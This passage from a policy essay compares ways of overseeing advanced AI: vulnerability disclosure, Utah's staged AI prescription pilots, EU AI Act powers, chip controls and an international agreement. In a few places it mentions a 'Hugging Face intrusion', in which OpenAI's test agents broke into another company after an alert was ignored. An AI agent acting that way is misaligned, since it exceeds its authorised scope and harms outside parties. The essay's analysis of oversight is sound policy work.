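Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had fixed 75 (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

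In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the small number of repairs suspicious and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details. Anthropic had already said that most flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, and that publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the totals without the details.

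Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That is strong evidence of progress between two Claude models, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' models.

Defenders had about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. They had about five months before a developer found that Zhipu's open-weight model was about as good at building attack tools. Anthropic reports that maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that the model finds. If organisations then take 43 to 87 days to install the fix, as the surveys by Verizon and Moody's suggest, fixing and installing together take about 8 to 14 weeks.

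A five-month head start is therefore long enough for flaws that defenders report early, but too short for many they report in the last two or three months. Paying more people to repair open-source software could help as much as a longer delay. Customers of Anthropic's security tool, who were mostly fixing their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model.

### Loosening the gate in stages

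Utah has tried a more gradual approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company's product if the industry's regulator agrees. Under the first such agreement on prescriptions, software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the number of drugs covered at 192.

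In the first phase, a doctor has to approve every renewal before a pharmacy receives it. In the second, a doctor checks renewals soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors review only a random sample. The software can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs such as opioids, and it has to pass complicated cases to a doctor.

The original agreement let Doctronic leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total, which averages little more than one renewal for each of the 192 drugs. Utah now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

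Even after 250 renewals without a serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. This estimate uses the rule that when a fault doesn't appear in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The test can catch frequent errors, but rare ones may show up only after the doctors have stopped checking every case.

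Later agreements, which let AI start new treatments, have stricter terms. Nolla Health's software may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels from an approved list. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. To move past this stage, the software must agree with them at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have made it stop. In the final stage, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

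That last check would be weak on its own. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were faulty, a 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. Utah therefore also requires the company to report a serious incident within 24 hours, after which every prescription goes back to full human review.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had approved Doctronic's pilot without consulting it, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a sound reason to let the first phase continue, but not to move to the next one. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals. The group's independence is useful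 because the office that runs the pilots is also responsible for encouraging innovation.

In early results, Doctronic's software generally agreed with doctors, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the company's own doctors supplied the data. The state has started an independent review.

Having two doctors check an acne prescription must cost more than having one doctor write it, so a company can afford the first stage only because it expects to move on to the next one. This gives the company a reason to supply evidence, but also to press for an early promotion. Each agreement, and the waiver it grants, ends within a year unless the state extends it.

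### The European Union's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has a more general control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

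Unlike the American letter, these powers come from a published law with a defined procedure. The Commission normally asks for information before it tests a model, and the developer can offer commitments before the Commission restricts anything. These safeguards make an arbitrary decision less likely, but a contested case would probably take months, so the process is better at changing how a company works than at stopping an attack already under way.

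How far the Act applies inside companies is less clear because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act's preamble expects developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. The preamble also says that purely internal use is exempt from the duties for models only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Internal use of an agent that copies an outsider's data may well not qualify. But a preamble guides how a law's articles are interpreted and can't override them, so a court could decide either way.

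The Act does give officials some warning before a model's release. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 computing operations, and it may learn this before training ends. But officials learn from the notice only that a large model exists, not what its agents are doing.

### Gates on models and gates on actions

The four real gates differ a good deal in how fast and how precisely they work.

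| Gate | Speed | Precision | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours, once officials had decided | Very low, since it removed access for everyone | Up to 18 days without the models | Other models with the same abilities |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | In place from the first day | High, with access only for chosen organisations | Everyone else had to wait | Models from other developers |
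| Utah's prescription pilots | Before each prescription at first, and within about a day of a serious incident later | High, with one company and a narrow task | Doctors' time | Rare errors, once doctors check only samples |
| EU AI Act | Probably months | Can single out one model | Legal and technical work for both sides | Internal research, possibly |

No one can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The AI Act applies to the developers of the most capable open-weight models, and the European Commission could make a developer stop offering its model in Europe. But a fine would do little to deter a developer with no European business.

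The Utah gate is less exposed to this problem because a pharmacist has to accept the prescription. Someone can ask a downloaded model about acne, but the pharmacist won't hand over a prescription cream without a licensed doctor's name on the order.

Owners of purely digital systems can copy this arrangement by requiring a delay or permission before an action takes effect. If a bank requires two employees to approve a large transfer, the rule applies equally to a request from a person, from Claude or from an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer, and the bank doesn't need to know which one made it. The bank could also limit delays for honest customers by holding only large first payments to new accounts.

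A built-in delay or permission check protects only the systems whose owners install it, and only against requests that go through it. A hacker who finds a flaw in a bank's software may be able to change account balances without approval, so the bank would still have to fix the flaw before a hacker exploits it.

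## How should oversight be divided, and what should come first?

Governments have too few experts and too little political support to pursue every control at once, and some controls reach further than others. A rule that two employees must approve large transfers protects one bank, while a limit on chips affects every developer who needs them. Researchers have argued for concentrating on one of four things: chips, the companies that build leading models, the places where people use AI, or an international agreement that inspectors verify through chips.

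### Chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute lets governments do three things. They can see who can train large models, for example through an international register of AI chips. They can steer computing power towards useful work, such as defensive research. They can also enforce rules, perhaps by requiring several parties to agree before a very large training run starts. Very few companies make the chips, so a government can do all three by dealing with a small part of the industry.

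The main objection is that a model can become much more capable after training. Goemans and colleagues point to the software that developers build around a model, which lets it use tools and check its own work. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. Such software costs little compared with training, and anyone can copy it after its developer publishes the design. A threshold on training compute does not account for these gains. But most of the impressive examples used leading models, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, so control over training still affects what the best systems can do.

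Sastry and colleagues saw limits to controlling chips. They warned that small, specialised models could be dangerous, and wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone and reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. Two of the lead authors, Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage, have since worked on complementary methods. Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should be used to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards they need. Brundage co-wrote a 2026 proposal for outside audits of safety and security at leading AI companies.

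### The companies that build the models

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call oversight of a whole organisation "entity governance". This includes who can halt a project, how staff report problems and whether a company needs authorisation to operate. They present it as a foundation for other controls rather than a replacement.

The best argument for regulating AI companies' conduct is that many risks arise before a company has a product. For example, only a rule about OpenAI's conduct could have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A government could also introduce such rules quickly because they would apply to a handful of companies it can already identify.

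Company oversight does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Licences may also protect large companies from new competitors, and formal procedures can turn into box-ticking. OpenAI had monitoring procedures, but its staff let the hacking test continue after an alert. An outside overseer could have stopped the test only if it had known about the alert and had the power to intervene.

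Companies could also agree on limits among themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to stopping at a shared limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. He expects major new abilities once the logarithm of this score falls to about 0.68–0.70.

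Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models both score 1.0 per word, but one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.6 (invented figures). Their scores per token are 0.77 and 0.63, so one seems not to have reached Pachocki's range and the other seems to have passed it. Scoring each model per character on the same text would solve this, although a company might still train on the test text or choose a text that suits it.

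### Places of use and resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should concentrate on making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher rules to get the same effect. Relying on a few approved models could also create new dangers. A flaw in a dominant model could expose everyone who had built products on it, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

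Resilience includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who want to use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Its great advantage is that it works regardless of where a threat comes from. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from a criminal with an open-weight model, a government with a secret one, and an attacker who doesn't use AI.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions. They agree that attackers don't have to wait for companies to adopt AI. But they regard an intervention as more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who haven't caused any harm,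 or bypasses normal government procedures.

The American order against Fable 5 responded to a possible misuse, cut off innocent customers and skipped review by other departments. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sympathetic to testing before release, which gives defenders time to prepare. They consider chip export controls a modest measure. They doubt that controls on access can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by more than a few months, and want governments to use those months to strengthen defences.

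But resilience requires thousands of organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for the coordination this needs. The slow repair of the flaws that Mythos Preview found is also discouraging.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes more basic assumptions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without making its goals safe. The Hugging Face intrusion also counts against part of the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor expected an unreliable system to fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail during a test, but they also broke into another company in the process.

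Narayanan and Kapoor propose releasing open models and encouraging competition. They acknowledge that these measures would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but that is difficult with open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

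### An international agreement verified through chips

MIRI has drafted an agreement with strict central limits, to be used if governments decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to build yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
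| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These rules would ban new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. They would also apply to some uses of existing models. Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s, so anyone running it would have to use a monitored facility. Smaller open-weight models would remain available to anyone.

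The chip limit would make secret training slow at first, but more efficient training methods could undermine it. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, 16 H100s would need almost five years to train a model that takes 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the computing needed tenfold a year, the same model would take only 10^22 operations two years from now, and the 16 chips could train it in 18 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction may be the draft's weakest part, because about half of the past innovations that Barnett studied would have been possible with 8 H100s. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find researchers working on forbidden ideas.

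The case for an international agreement is that competitors would catch up with any country that paused alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expect another country to catch up within a couple of years. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence, which would face the same problem if the United States acted alone. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still deter or detect countries that refuse to join. The draft agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted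 cyber or military attacks.

Many people who build AI want a way to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools this would require. Two months later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

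Governments are much further from agreement. The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) considers a sweeping deal unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept permanent second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. Americans may be equally reluctant, since Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

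MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. They could start with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about large training runs and test ways of checking each other. These early steps would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to a ban.

### What physical chokepoints cost

A limit on chips or training also holds back useful work. MIRI's draft would permit specialised AI for medicine, but biologists also rely on general models, so the exemption would preserve only part of the benefit. If a control caused a six-month delay to a medicine that would save 20,000 lives a year (an invented figure), 10,000 people would die who might have lived. Governments that held back robot factories to prevent an industrial explosion might also delay cheaper solar panels, transformers and power lines.

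Chokepoints also give power to whoever holds them. The United States has used its position in the chip industry mainly against China, and China has used its position in magnets against American manufacturers. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council, and each could veto the council's decisions. Other countries would initially have no vote. Companies can use their position too. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions during disputes with governments. If licensing left only two or three suppliers of advanced models, such threats would be harder to ignore.

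Inspection creates further risks, because people who check how a company uses its chips may learn its trade secrets or see its customers' private data. Sastry and colleagues suggest technical protections for privacy, legal safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies still need control.

Physical controls may do their most lasting harm by encouraging excluded buyers to develop substitutes. China's effort to make its own chips and memory is an example, though China also has other motives. A government that uses a chokepoint to win a trade dispute may therefore be less able to prevent a much greater danger later. This is a strong reason to save physical controls for serious risks that less burdensome measures can't address.

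### Which controls should governments build first?

People who want digital oversight first can point to the Hugging Face intrusion, which shows that the harm has already begun. Governments can also introduce some digital measures quickly, such as a duty to report incidents or a second approval for risky actions.

The case for putting physical controls first depends on how long they take to build. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and a control that depends on new hardware or international inspectors would need more time after the law was ready. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes chips more likely to spread and their supply more likely to become less concentrated. Ansari estimates that chip making could stop being concentrated as early as 2032. A government that waits for clear evidence of catastrophic danger may therefore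 be too late to use this chokepoint.

To see how much depends on the speed of AI progress, suppose a government can afford either an international chip register with inspections or stronger checks at banks, hospitals and other places that use AI, but not both. If progress is slow, the total risk is spread evenly over the next 12 years. If it is fast, all of the risk comes within 5 years and each measure loses effectiveness twice as quickly. These numbers are illustrative.

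| | Chip register | Checks at places of use |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | 4 years | 1 year |
| Share of risk prevented in the first working year | 60% | 25% |
| Yearly loss of effectiveness, slow progress | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly loss of effectiveness, fast progress | 20% | 10% |
| Share of total risk prevented, slow progress | 28% | 18% |
| Share of total risk prevented, fast progress | 12% | 17% |

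If c is the share prevented in the first working year, d the yearly loss, s the set-up time and H the number of years over which the risk falls, the share of total risk prevented is

c × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)^(H − s − 1)] / H

With fast progress, the register works only in the fifth year, so it prevents 60% ÷ 5, or 12%, of the total. The checks work for four years and prevent 17%. With slow progress, the register works for eight years, and its wider coverage makes it the better choice. The fast-progress ranking is sensitive to the length of the risk period. If the risk were spread over six years instead of five, with the same fast losses, the register would prevent slightly more than the checks, at 18% against 17%.

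The answer changes again if the government can fund both but has to start one a year later. Assume they prevent different harms, so their effects add up. With fast progress, starting the register first prevents about 26% of the total risk. Starting the checks first prevents only 17%, because the register would be ready just as the five years ended. With slow progress, the order hardly matters (45% against 44%). A government that expects to build both should therefore usually start with the one that takes longer, even if the quicker one would do more good by itself.

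If the greatest danger will arrive within four years, however, the register will prevent nothing and the government should begin with the checks instead. Nobody knows the date well enough to assume that it will fall before or after then. But a government may not have to delay either measure, because they mostly need different people. Chip engineers and customs officers can build the register while bank regulators and hospital technicians work on the checks.
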